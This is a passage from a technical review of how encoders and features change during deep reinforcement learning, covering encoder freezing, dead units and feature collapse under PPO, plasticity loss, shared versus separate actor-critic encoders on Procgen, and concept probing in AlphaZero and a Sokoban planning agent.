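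The Atari agent, Rainbow, learns from reward alone by estimating the value of each action. The Control Suite agent, CURL, adds a loss that trains the features of two crops of the same frame to be similar, so its encoder learns from more than the control objective.

Chen, Lee and colleagues computed attention maps for two Atari games and one Control Suite task by averaging the size of the encoder's responses over all channels at each position. The maps changed significantly in the first 20 per cent of training and little after that. These maps show where the encoder responds strongly but not what each channel responds to, so two channels could swap responses without changing the map.

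They also computed the SVCCA similarity between each layer and itself 10,000 steps later on the walker's walking task. The convolutional layers changed little over each interval, while the higher layers of the policy and value networks kept changing. Small changes can still add up. If each interval left a correlation of 0.99 and the changes were unrelated, the correlation after fifty intervals would be about 0.61.

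The freezing experiments are better evidence because they test whether later changes to the encoder were needed. Chen, Lee and colleagues froze the encoder after 50,000 or 100,000 steps in Atari and after 10,000 to 80,000 in the Control Suite. For the same number of steps, the frozen agents matched the unfrozen ones in Atari and did slightly worse on two Control Suite tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. For the same amount of computation, they did better, scoring 4,124 instead of 2,326 in the game Qbert, because each update took less computation and they could make more of them. The results somewhat overstate how well freezing works because they use the best of several freezing times, though in the game Amidar, the choice between 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 steps made little difference.

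In the Control Suite, the first fully connected layer was frozen as well, even though the policy's version of that layer normally keeps changing. Performance fell only slightly, which suggests that much of this later change wasn't necessary.

Once the encoder is frozen, a given image always produces the same features, so any further improvement has to come from the later layers. Chen, Lee and colleagues also froze an encoder after an agent had trained for 60,000 steps to make the walker stand, then trained the later layers to make the walker walk or a one-legged body hop. A probe on the frozen features would give the same reading for the same image, but a feature's effect on the action could change completely. Researchers can therefore keep early findings about what a frozen feature encodes, but have to repeat tests of how it affects the action.

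Layers near the input do not always settle first. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), which does not study control agents, the earliest stage was the least stable, with a CKA of only about 0.64 between neighbouring checkpoints.

### Why a frozen random encoder does badly

Chen, Lee and colleagues conclude that the encoder still needs some training on the task to learn useful features, citing earlier experiments in which a frozen random encoder was ineffective. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, found that a random encoder's output can already contain useful information. In Pong, a linear probe recovered the positions of the ball and both paddles from six random encoders with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Yet none of the agents using those encoders reached a score of 18, out of a possible 21, in 50 million steps.

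Norton traces the difficulty to the form of the features. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the features have a large constant part and vary little around it. He measures this with the offset, the length of the average feature vector divided by the spread around it:

γ = ‖mean(F)‖ / √(sum of the variances of F's columns),

where F has one row of features per screen. A random encoder roughly preserves the offset of the pixels, which is about 25 in Pong.

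Suppose a feature is 100 when the ball is on the left and 102 when it is on the right. A ReLU unit in the next layer with a weight of −1 and no bias gets −100 or −102 and outputs 0 either way. A unit that outputs 0 on every screen, called a dead unit, gets no gradient from the loss, so ordinary training cannot make it active again.

Subtracting the average screen from every screen lowers the offset without changing the game. Norton trained the same six networks with and without this subtraction, and with the encoder frozen or trained. The table gives the lowest and highest of the six results. A unit in the 64-unit layer after the encoder counts as live if it is active on at least 1 per cent of screens.

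| Encoder and screens | Pong: million steps to a score of 18 | Pong: live units | Breakout: average training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, ordinary | not reached in 50 | 3–6 | 15–27 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 3.3–4.6 | 59–63 | 21–24 |
| Trained, ordinary | 2.8–4.6 | 63–64 | 219–241 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 1.7–2.3 | 64 | 226–254 |

In Pong, then, the random encoder failed mainly because the next layer could not learn from its output, even though that output contained information about the ball. Subtracting the offset also changed the overall size of that layer's inputs, so the offset may not be the whole cause. In Breakout, the frozen encoder stayed about 200 points behind even after the subtraction, and Norton does not know why.

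In every run, the trained encoders' offset fell from at least 13 to below 2 within the first 1.5 million of 50 million steps. This agrees with the early change that Chen, Lee and colleagues saw, at least for one property of the features.

### How features collapse under PPO

Features that are not frozen can deteriorate if training continues for long enough. Moalla, Miele and colleagues found this in agents trained with PPO (*No Representation, No Trust*, 2024). They examined the last hidden layer, just before the action probabilities. Chen, Lee and colleagues found stable features in the earlier convolutional layers, so the two results do not conflict.

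Moalla and colleagues recorded this layer's outputs on a batch of N observations as a matrix Φ with N rows and one column per unit. If σ₁, σ₂, … are its singular values from largest to smallest, the feature rank is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) > 0.99.

For singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, the first direction gives 0.907, the first two give 0.989 and the first three give 0.998, so the rank is 3. Because the formula does not subtract the mean, a large constant part can keep the rank low even when the features vary.

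They also measured plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning. They trained the network from a checkpoint for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialized one, then recorded the remaining error, which they call capacity loss.

Some agents played six Atari games for 100 million frames each. Others controlled four simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from joint readings instead of images. Each setting had five runs, with separate networks for the actor and the critic.

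Each PPO update changes the policy, so the next batch of experience contains different states and advantages, and the network starts training on it with weights fitted to earlier data. Over many batches, the inputs to the units of the last hidden layer grew larger in every game and task. Eventually more units died and the feature rank fell. More passes over each batch made this happen sooner, which is consistent with fitting each batch too closely being the cause.

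The rank declined in five of the six games. Moalla and colleagues also tried two activation functions on each of four MuJoCo tasks, and the rank declined in seven of the eight settings. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four MuJoCo tasks. In a collapsed agent, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the output depended only on constant bias terms. The agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities on every screen.

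### Why clipping stops protecting the policy

PPO's clipping is supposed to prevent sudden changes of this kind. Once an action's probability in a given state has moved far enough, that state and action stop contributing to the update. But updates for other states can still change the probability. Moalla and colleagues analyse a case with two states, x and y, and a single live feature φ. The probability of action 1 in state s is

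p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d·φ(s))),

where d is the difference between the head's weights for the two actions.

Let φ(x) = 1 and φ(y) = 3. At d = 0, action 1 has probability 0.5 in both states. Suppose action 1 turned out well in both, so training raises d. Suppose also that clipping starts when a probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, or 0.6. State y reaches that limit first, at d = 0.135, and stops contributing to the update. At that point p(x) is only 0.53, so updates from x keep raising d until p(x) also reaches 0.6, at d = 0.405. By then p(y) is 0.77, or 1.54 times its old value. If the two states had depended on separate features, the updates from x would not have changed p(y).

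The experiments fit this account. In the game Phoenix, feature rank had no significant relation to how far probabilities fell below the clipping limit as long as the rank was high. Once the rank dropped to single digits, probabilities fell much further below the limit. Capacity loss rose sharply around the same time, which helps explain why the agents did not recover. The link between rank and clipping violations holds mainly near the collapse, so broken clipping cannot explain the long decline before it.

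Moalla and colleagues then intervened on the features directly. They added a penalty on how far the inputs to the last hidden layer move during an update, a method they call Proximal Feature Optimization:

L_PFO = E[ Σ_t ‖φ_new(s_t) − φ_old(s_t)‖² ]

Here φ denotes those inputs, before the activation function. Penalizing the inputs matters because a dead unit's output passes no gradient. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, the penalty raised the rank, reduced the number of dead units and the violations, and prevented any collapse in the 15 runs of each game. This is better evidence than the correlations that the features contribute to the collapse, although a penalty that slows the features probably slows the whole policy too.

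The networks in these experiments were small and had no normalization layers, so collapse may be more or less frequent in other designs. It is also unclear why the features deteriorate. *SingularClip* (2026) reviews several explanations for the loss of plasticity, including changing training targets and a loss surface that has lost many of its usable directions.

### Plasticity loss in other agents and larger encoders

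*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), tested which part of a visual agent loses plasticity. Their agent, DrQ-v2, reuses stored experience and normally trains on randomly shifted copies of its images. Without the shifts, far fewer of the critic's units stayed active, while the number of active units in the encoder changed in much the same way with or without them. The shifts also helped greatly when the encoder was a frozen ImageNet network, which does not train and so cannot lose plasticity. Ma and colleagues conclude that the critic is the bottleneck, and that its loss of plasticity becomes irreversible unless it is countered early in training.

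In Moalla and colleagues' Phoenix runs, by contrast, the actor's features collapsed while the critic's rank was still high. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that the critic matters more in algorithms such as SAC, a relative of DrQ-v2, because their critics learn from targets based partly on the critics' own estimates. PPO's critic learns mostly from the returns of recent play.

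Enlarging the network can cause similar problems. In *Mind the GAP!*, Sokar and Castro (2025) made every layer of a Rainbow agent four times wider and counted dormant units, whose average output is tiny compared with the rest of their layer. The dense layer after the encoder had the largest share of dormant units, and the convolutional layers had few. Performance suffered about as much when they enlarged only that dense layer, giving the network as many weights as the fully widened one.

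Averaging each response map to a single number before the dense layer reduced dormancy and improved overall performance on 60 Atari games. This is surprising because averaging discards the positions that Levine and colleagues designed their robot's network to preserve.

An agent with dead units or low-rank features can still play well. One of Norton's Pong agents from an earlier study had only three live units in the layer after its encoder and still finished with a score of +18.8. *AltNet* (2025) notes that plasticity loss is not always visible in an agent's returns, so good scores do not rule it out.

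A falling rank has accompanied failing performance in at least one larger system as well. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) followed UniZero, a single agent that learns eight Atari games together, and measured its effective rank:

erank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k),

where p_k is each singular value's share of their sum. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, and the value falls towards 1 as one of them comes to dominate. UniZero's effective rank declined as its performance collapsed.

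Few experiments have tested whether large encoders also settle early. Chen, Lee and colleagues tried SEER with a 15-layer encoder on two Control Suite tasks, with three runs each, and got better performance for the same computation. This suggests that early freezing still works at that size, but the encoder is small by current standards, and comparing at equal computation can hide worse performance per step. Sokar and Castro found that convolutional layers stayed active when widened, but this does not show that the layers stopped changing.

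*Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) found that, for encoders pretrained on other images, freezing the early layers while training the later ones did no harm, and improved learning in Habitat, a simulator of indoor navigation. The 20-point drop from freezing DINOv2 in the previous section is consistent with early settling, since that encoder was never trained on the task.

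### What collapse does to an earlier interpretation

Suppose a researcher finds halfway through training that a feature in the last hidden layer tracks the ball, and that raising it moves the paddle right. Later the layer collapses, and the feature is 0 on every screen. The policy head's weight on the feature may not have changed, so anyone who looks only at the weights will see the same link between ball and paddle as before. Setting the feature to 1 by hand will still move the paddle right, even though no screen now produces that value. Moving the ball in the image would reveal the change, because it no longer affects the action.

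A probe on the collapsed layer would also fail to decode the ball's position, but a probe on the convolutional layers might well succeed, given how much information Norton's random encoders retained. In that case, the position could be decoded from the encoder, but the policy would not be using it.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. As the rank of the features falls, quantities that once had separate directions, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, can end up sharing one. These two positions nearly match in a good player's games, so a probe for the ball may score as well as before even though the feature now responds to both.

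The similarity measures can also miss collapse. SVCCA averages over the smaller set of directions, so if thirty directions shrink to one that was among the original thirty, ρ̄ is still 1. CKA can stay close to 1 if the lost directions carried little variance, and it is undefined once every unit is dead, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A similarity score between checkpoints therefore helps detect collapse only when read together with the feature rank at each checkpoint.

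## Procgen agents: what the policy and the value estimate each need from the encoder

Many image-based agents share one encoder between the actor and the critic. This saves computation, but a given feature may help choose the action, estimate the value, or both. Researchers have studied this mostly on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*.

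A program generates each Procgen level from a seed number, which fixes the layout, the artwork and the positions of objects. The agent receives a 64×64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. Researchers usually train it on a fixed set of, for example, 200 levels and test it on levels it has never played. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents overfitted badly to small sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

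### Two gradients into one encoder

Let L_π be the policy's loss, L_V the critic's squared error and c the weight on the critic's error, often 0.5. A shared encoder then receives

∂L/∂φ = (∂L_π/∂z + c · ∂L_V/∂z) · ∂z/∂φ

In the paddle game, suppose the agent wins every point of a game to 21. The remaining reward is 21 minus the score, so the critic's head can compute V = 21 − z₂ from the score feature z₂, while the policy head still computes a = 2·z₁ from the ball feature z₁. The policy loss corrects only z₁, and the critic's loss corrects only z₂. Training now improves z₂, but changing z₂ still doesn't affect the action.

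*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal always lies to the right. The agent should move right in the opening frames of both levels in the example, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.999, so the two frames are worth 9.76 and 9.51. Neither frame shows how long its level is, so the critic can predict the difference only by recognizing the level, for instance from its background.

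The critic seems to memorize how many steps remain in a level when it is trained on few levels. When Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on 200 levels, its value estimates in a Ninja level rose almost linearly from the first step to the last. After training on 10,000 levels, this linear trend disappeared. Raileanu and Fergus argue that a policy sharing the critic's features can pick up the same accidental cues and then fail on new levels.

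### Four measures and an assembly line

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared encoders with separate ones by estimating the mutual information between the features and several other quantities. For two variables X and Y, this is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log [ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. It is 0 if X and Y are independent, and it grows as knowing one narrows down the other. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can recover, but mutual information counts it in any form.

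Write Z for the features at one step and Z′ for those at the next. The four measures are:

- I(Z;L), how well the features identify the current level
- I(Z;V), how well they predict the reward from that step to the end of the episode
- I((Z,Z′);A), how well the features before and after a step identify the action taken
- I(Z;Z′), how much the features at one step reveal about those at the next

Garcin and colleagues call an encoder optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss with the fewest distinct outputs. They apply this definition to an imaginary assembly line, where the agent accepts or rejects each part and accepting a defective one ends the episode. Levels differ in the number, order and specifications of their parts. The actor's optimal encoder has two outputs, one for accept and one for reject, while the critic's needs one for each possible value, because the value depends on how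 many parts are left.

Here are two small levels, with 1 point for each right decision and no discounting.

| Level | Part | Condition | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | good | accept | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | defective | reject | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | good | accept | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | good | accept | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | defective | reject | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | good | accept | 1 |

The critic outputs 2 both for a part that should be accepted and for one that should be rejected, so a policy head that received only this number could not tell which to accept. Garcin and colleagues note that its best response would be to reject every part, which at least keeps the episode going.

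The critic's encoder also carries more information about the level, since only level 1 produces a 4 or a 3. If the six rows are equally likely, I(Z;L) is 0.17 nats for the critic and 0.03 nats for the actor. The actor's figure is above zero because defects make up a quarter of level 1 and half of level 2. The critic's outputs count down, so each one predicts the next, but if defects occur at random, the actor's current output doesn't help predict its next one.

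From this, Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared encoder generally cannot be optimal for both. Their conclusion depends on requiring an optimal encoder to have the fewest possible outputs. An encoder that output both the decision and the count would give both heads everything they need, and ordinary training has no term that penalizes the extra output. Whether sharing does harm therefore depends on how the policy head uses the extra information, which only experiments can show.

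### What changed when the encoders were separated

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on all 16 games, with 200 levels and 25 million steps per game. They then had the trained agents play the training levels again and computed the four measures from 4,096 time steps of that play. The table shows the PPO results as changes from the value for a shared encoder, so the actor and critic columns have the same baseline.

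| Measure | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Level identity, I(Z;L) | −20% | +35% |
| Value, I(Z;V) | +37% | +41% |
| Action between two steps, I((Z,Z′);A) | +23% | −48% |
| Consecutive states, I(Z;Z′) | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the assembly line. The changes in the last row look large partly because the starting value is small. The plotted averages range from about 0 to 0.6. A shared value of 0.1, for example, would become 0.004 for the actor and 0.42 for the critic.

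The actor's features gained 37 per cent in value information when the actor had its own encoder, which is surprising because that encoder no longer receives the critic's gradient. Garcin and colleagues divided the value information in the features by the value information in the frames themselves, and got 89.3 per cent for the shared encoder and 90.1 per cent for the separate actor. The two encoders therefore kept about the same share of the value information, but the separate actor's frames contained more of it, because the critic still influences the policy through the advantage and so affects which frames the agent encounters.

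The same division gives a different result for level identity. The shared encoder kept 65.2 per cent of the level information in the frames, the separate actor 52.3 per cent and the separate critic 88.4 per cent. The actor's and critic's figures are 0.80 and 1.36 times the shared encoder's, which accounts almost exactly for the −20 and +35 per cent changes. The changes in the level row therefore come from the encoders, while those in the value row come mostly from the data.

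The actor's 23 per cent rise is also weak evidence about the encoder. The features already hold all the information in the current frame about the agent's choice, whether the encoders are shared or separate, so the rise may come from a less random policy rather than an encoder that extracts more.

### Level information and the generalization gap

Garcin and colleagues also give a bound on the generalization error, the average return on the training levels minus the average return on all levels:

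error ≤ √( (2D² / |L|) · I(Z_A;L) )

Here Z_A denotes the actor's features, |L| is the number of training levels, and no value may exceed D/2 in magnitude. The bound holds when the training levels are drawn at random from the full range and the policy depends on the image only through Z_A.

In Ninja, D is 20. With 200 levels and an I(Z_A;L) of 2.5, which is within the range Garcin and colleagues plot, the bound on the generalisation gap is 3.2 points. Raileanu and Fergus's PPO agents averaged 7.3 on training levels and 5.9 on the full range, a gap of 1.4. Reducing I(Z_A;L) by 20 per cent lowers the bound by about 11 per cent, but the actual gap may not shrink.

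The meaning of L is also a problem. Suppose an assembly-line encoder has memorized the right decision for every training part, and every level has the same share of defects. Its output, accept or reject, then carries no information about the current level, so the bound is zero. But the memorized decisions are useless on new levels, so the return falls there. The bound seems to require a measure of how much the trained policy depends on which levels were in the training set. The measured I(Z_A;L) is better treated as a possible symptom of overfitting.

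Level information in the encoder is also an unreliable symptom of poor generalization. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO, trains the actor's encoder to predict value. With separate encoders, its actor kept 75.5 per cent of the level information, more than PPO's shared encoder. Yet PPG scored 52 per cent higher than PPO on test levels in Raileanu and Fergus's experiments.

Garcin and colleagues suggest that value information helps the actor when it applies across levels and hurts the actor when it is specific to one level. PPG trains the actor's encoder to predict value, using batches pooled from 32 rounds of play. When the researchers changed the size of these batches, performance improved only when the batches were large and varied.

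### Interference, reuse or different needs

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) gave two other reasons to separate the actor from the critic. One is interference, in which a gradient step that improves the value estimate makes the policy worse. The other is that the critic can learn from the same batch many more times than the policy can. In their experiments, one pass over each batch was nearly always enough for the policy, while extra value training helped up to about six passes.

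PPG worked almost as well with a single shared network as with two when the critic's gradient was blocked from the encoder except during occasional separate phases. A shared encoder can evidently serve both the policy and the value estimate if the critic's gradient arrives at the right times. This suggests that the two objectives interfere with each other during training, rather than being fundamentally incompatible.

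Garcin and colleagues attribute the interference and reuse explanations to Raileanu and Fergus as well, but that earlier paper mainly argued that value estimates need level-specific information. Raileanu and Fergus tried to rule out interference as the full explanation. Their agent has two networks, and its policy network also learns to predict the advantage, which depends less on the length of the level than value does. When they made the policy network predict value instead, test scores fell. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a value gradient again reached the policy's encoder and could have interfered there.

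Simply splitting the networks has had opposite results in different studies. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO did much worse on Procgen with separate networks than with a shared one. Raileanu and Fergus argue that the policy gradient is too sparse and noisy to train an image encoder alone, much as Allchin found with reward on the automaton tasks. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, however, separate encoders improved PPO's scores on training and test levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters.

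The amount of data reuse may explain the disagreement. Garcin and colleagues' shared agent made three passes over each batch, but their separate agent made one pass for the actor and nine for the critic, so their comparison changes both the encoder sharing and the number of passes. The difference in passes alone could leave the actor with less level information and the critic with more. Their PPG experiments suggest this too, since extra updates raised the level information in the actor's encoder. Training separate encoders with three passes each would show how much of the −20 and +35 per cent remains.

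Garcin and colleagues accept that the explanations can all be true. The benefit of separate encoders also depends on the setting. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that they did not always help substantially unless the agent also collected data from many parallel environments. Designers still disagree about whether to separate the networks. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks for the reason Raileanu and Fergus gave, while *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) argues that its critic does not need a second recurrent encoder.

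### How far to trust the estimates

Garcin and colleagues estimated the trained encoder's mutual information from distances, because the probabilities needed to compute it exactly are unknown. For each sampled time step, their estimator finds the third-nearest neighbour among the other steps. If steps from the same level lie closer together than steps in general, the features carry information about the level. With 4,096 steps and 200 levels, there are only about 20 steps per level.

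A reversible mixing such as M doesn't change the exact mutual information, but it can change an estimate based on distances. If the paddle game's encoder made its score feature 1,000 times larger, each frame's nearest neighbours would be frames with similar scores, wherever the ball was. The estimated information about the ball would drop, although a head with suitably rescaled weights would produce the same output as before. Some of the difference between the actor and the critic could therefore come from the scale of their features, but Garcin and colleagues found broadly similar results with other distance measures and numbers of neighbours.

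The estimator is less accurate for the frames, each of which contains 12,288 numbers. It sometimes underestimates how much information they contain so badly that the features appear to contain more than the frame they came from, which is impossible. Garcin and colleagues cap the ratio at 100 per cent in those cases, but smaller underestimates would still make figures such as 90.1 per cent too high.

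They also measured only at the end of training. The actor's encoder may never have learned the missing level information, or it may have learned it early and lost it later, perhaps through the kind of deterioration that precedes collapse under PPO. Repeating the estimates at several checkpoints, on one fixed set of frames, would distinguish these cases and remove the effect of differences in the data each agent collects.

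### Tracing a feature to both outputs

None of the four measures tests whether the policy uses the information. Testing this in a shared encoder requires measuring each feature's effect on the action probabilities and on the value estimate separately. In the paddle game, raising z₂ by 1 lowers the value by 1 without changing the action, while raising z₁ by 1 changes only the action, by 2. An attribution that starts from the value output, like the one in the CoinRun study described later, would assign everything to z₂ and nothing to z₁, even though z₁ is the only feature that affects how the paddle moves.

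The Ninja backgrounds allow a similar test on a real agent. An experimenter could replace an opening frame's background with one from a longer level, then record the value estimate and the probability of moving right. If the value falls but the probability doesn't change, only the critic uses the background feature. If both change, the policy has also learned the critic's shortcut, as Raileanu and Fergus suspect.

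When the actor and critic have separate encoders, the critic's features cannot affect any action during play, so deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. Those features influence the policy only during training, through the advantages used to train the actor and the frames it learns from. Detecting that influence would require changing the critic during training and comparing the resulting policies.

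## Chess, Sokoban and hide-and-seek agents: probing for known concepts

In a board game or a simulated world, a program can extract the exact position of every piece, box or opponent. Researchers can therefore list concepts in advance and train a probe for each. They have done this at many checkpoints of a chess agent and a Sokoban agent, which shows when each concept became decodable. Only the Sokoban studies include the interventions needed to find out whether the policy used a concept.

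### Building a probe

The experimenter first chooses a quantity c, such as the number of pieces under attack, and runs the network on N inputs. For each input, the experimenter records the features z_n and the true value c_n. The true values, or labels, can come from a simulator, from a chess engine or, if the concept concerns the future, from what the agent went on to do. With the network held fixed, the experimenter then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

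(1/N) Σ (w·z_n + b − c_n)² + λ Σ |w_i|

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a regularization penalty, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Without this penalty, a linear model with thousands of features can fit noise in its training data. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic model replaces the linear one.

Researchers score the probe on inputs they did not use to fit it. In games and videos, these inputs should come from separate episodes, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

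A held-out score still needs to be compared with baselines. A second probe, trained on the raw input, shows how much a linear model can decode without the network. A third, trained on activations from the same network with random weights, shows how much the architecture contributes before any learning. Random layers can make a quantity easier to decode by turning the input into many more numbers.

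McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* that an untrained network can look surprisingly well organized. They trained policies to pick up an object with a simulated robot arm. Some policies received camera images. Others received latent codes, which are short lists of numbers produced by an autoencoder. This network had been trained beforehand to compress the images and reconstruct them. The researchers projected each policy's 64 hidden outputs onto three dimensions and coloured each frame by its reward.

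Frames with similar rewards lay close together in both the trained latent-code policy and the trained image policy. The latent-code policy showed much the same structure when its weights were random, with each of four initialization methods, but the untrained image policy did not. Someone who had looked only at the trained latent-code policy could easily have attributed this structure to policy learning, although it came from the autoencoder.

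The evidence is a set of plots judged by eye, each from three successful episodes. The reward rises as the gripper approaches the object, so any network that keeps similar inputs close together will tend to produce a smooth band of colour. The shapeless plot for the untrained image policy doesn't show that information was missing either. When Norton's random encoders were used to play Pong, the play gave no sign that they encoded the ball's position, but a linear probe could recover it.

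### AlphaZero: which concepts appeared when

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed its network for human chess concepts across a million training steps.

AlphaZero's input is a stack of 119 planes, each 8 by 8 squares. Most planes mark where one kind of piece stands, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize pieces from pixels. AlphaZero is still relevant to joint training because a single loss trains 20 shared blocks of layers, a policy head and a value head together from random weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any feature. The policy head learns to match the move probabilities from a tree search that the network guides, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game.

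Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which gives separate scores for factors such as material and king safety. McGrath and colleagues added 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on held-out positions. As baselines, they probed the input planes and tried to predict random numbers. Because the positions and labels stayed the same, any change in score between checkpoints had to come from a change in the network.

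Stockfish's total score was barely decodable early in training. The R² for decoding it began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at around 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, it exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks. Many other concepts started to become easier to decode at around 32,000 steps. One was whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, which also became easier to decode from block to block. Anticipating that threat requires working out the consequences of the opponent's moves, which the input planes do not include.

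McGrath and colleagues also fitted a model in the other direction, predicting the value head's output from Stockfish's scores. Material started to matter at 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Before he saw these results, Kramnik thought from sample games that the 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step one mainly because it understood material better, and that the 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step one mainly because of king safety. The fitted model and Kramnik's reading of the games therefore give much the same order. Neither shows that the network computes its evaluation from the features the probes found, because a concept can predict the value output without being used to compute it.

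### Concepts that became harder to decode

In well-trained networks, probes for Stockfish's threat, material and imbalance scores did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. For imbalance, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, the drop in the later layers appeared after about 100,000 training steps.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either use the information and then discard it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, the concept would be an intermediate step in the computation. They also suggest that AlphaZero may value material differently from Stockfish, whose material score includes terms that depend on the position. The simple difference in piece counts became easier to decode with depth. A falling probe score for "material" may therefore mean that the network's measure diverges from Stockfish's in later layers,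 even though the network still encodes which side has more pieces.

The penalty on the weights can also lower a score. Suppose one channel marks the square of any queen that can be captured. The information is spread over 64 positions, and a probe that has to set most of its weights to zero may keep nonzero weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger. If training spread a concept more widely across the board, the score would fall even though the network had lost no information about the concept.

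McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe's score for White was much higher than Stockfish's, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search plays the exchange out. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network's evaluation has to account for the capture.

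All these probes depended on concepts that people had already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead used AlphaZero's training history to find complex positions and extracted concepts from them without labels. The researchers kept concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and that were new compared with human games. They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these concepts from puzzles.

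### Sokoban: labels from the agent's own future

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure. It solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. Like AlphaZero, it received input planes that mark what is on each square, and its encoder and both heads were trained together.

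The agent has three recurrent convolutional layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. Bush and colleagues tested whether those numbers encode two concepts about the square's future:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from watching the agent finish the episode.

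Most squares are labelled "never" (about nine in ten for the box concept), so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1, averaged over the five values. For "up", F1 combines the share of the probe's "up" answers that are right with the share of true "up" squares it finds. The table gives the average F1 scores for the last layer, calculated from their figures for each value.

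| Concept | Probe reads | Agent's features | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's approach | one square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's approach | 3 by 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | one square | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 3 by 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Probes trained on the agent's features performed much better than probes trained on the raw input. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the raw-input probe far more than the feature probe, so the agent evidently stores most of what it has computed about a square in the features at that square's position.

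If the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, a probe should be able to read the action it will take two, five or ten steps later. Probes that read the whole board did this only a little better than the raw-input baseline. The plan seems instead to take the form of a map with a direction for each square.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then used the probes to change the features. A probe has one weight vector for each value of a concept, and adding the vector for "right" to a square's features should make the agent treat that square as one where it will go right. They built 200 levels, from 25 designs, in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate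 direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from random probes.

| Layer | Agent's path: trained / random (%) | Box's route: trained / random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 / 33.7 | 56.2 / 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 / 29.8 | 72.7 / 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 / 27.8 | 80.6 / 4.1 |

The trained vectors did much better than the random ones, so these features affect which way the agent goes. The control was necessary because random vectors succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six cases. Similar interventions also enabled the agent to solve some levels in another set, all of which it normally failed.

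How well a probe decoded a concept was a poor predictor of how well an intervention worked. For the box concept, the one-square probe had an F1 of 0.87 at layers 1 and 3 and 0.93 at layer 2. The interventions, however, worked best at layer 3 and worst at layer 1.

The concepts appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million of the 250 million training steps and trained new probes on each. Most of the rise in the probes' F1 scores happened in that period, and the scores improved slightly afterward. Over the same checkpoints, the agent also began to solve more levels when it had to stand still for five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers.

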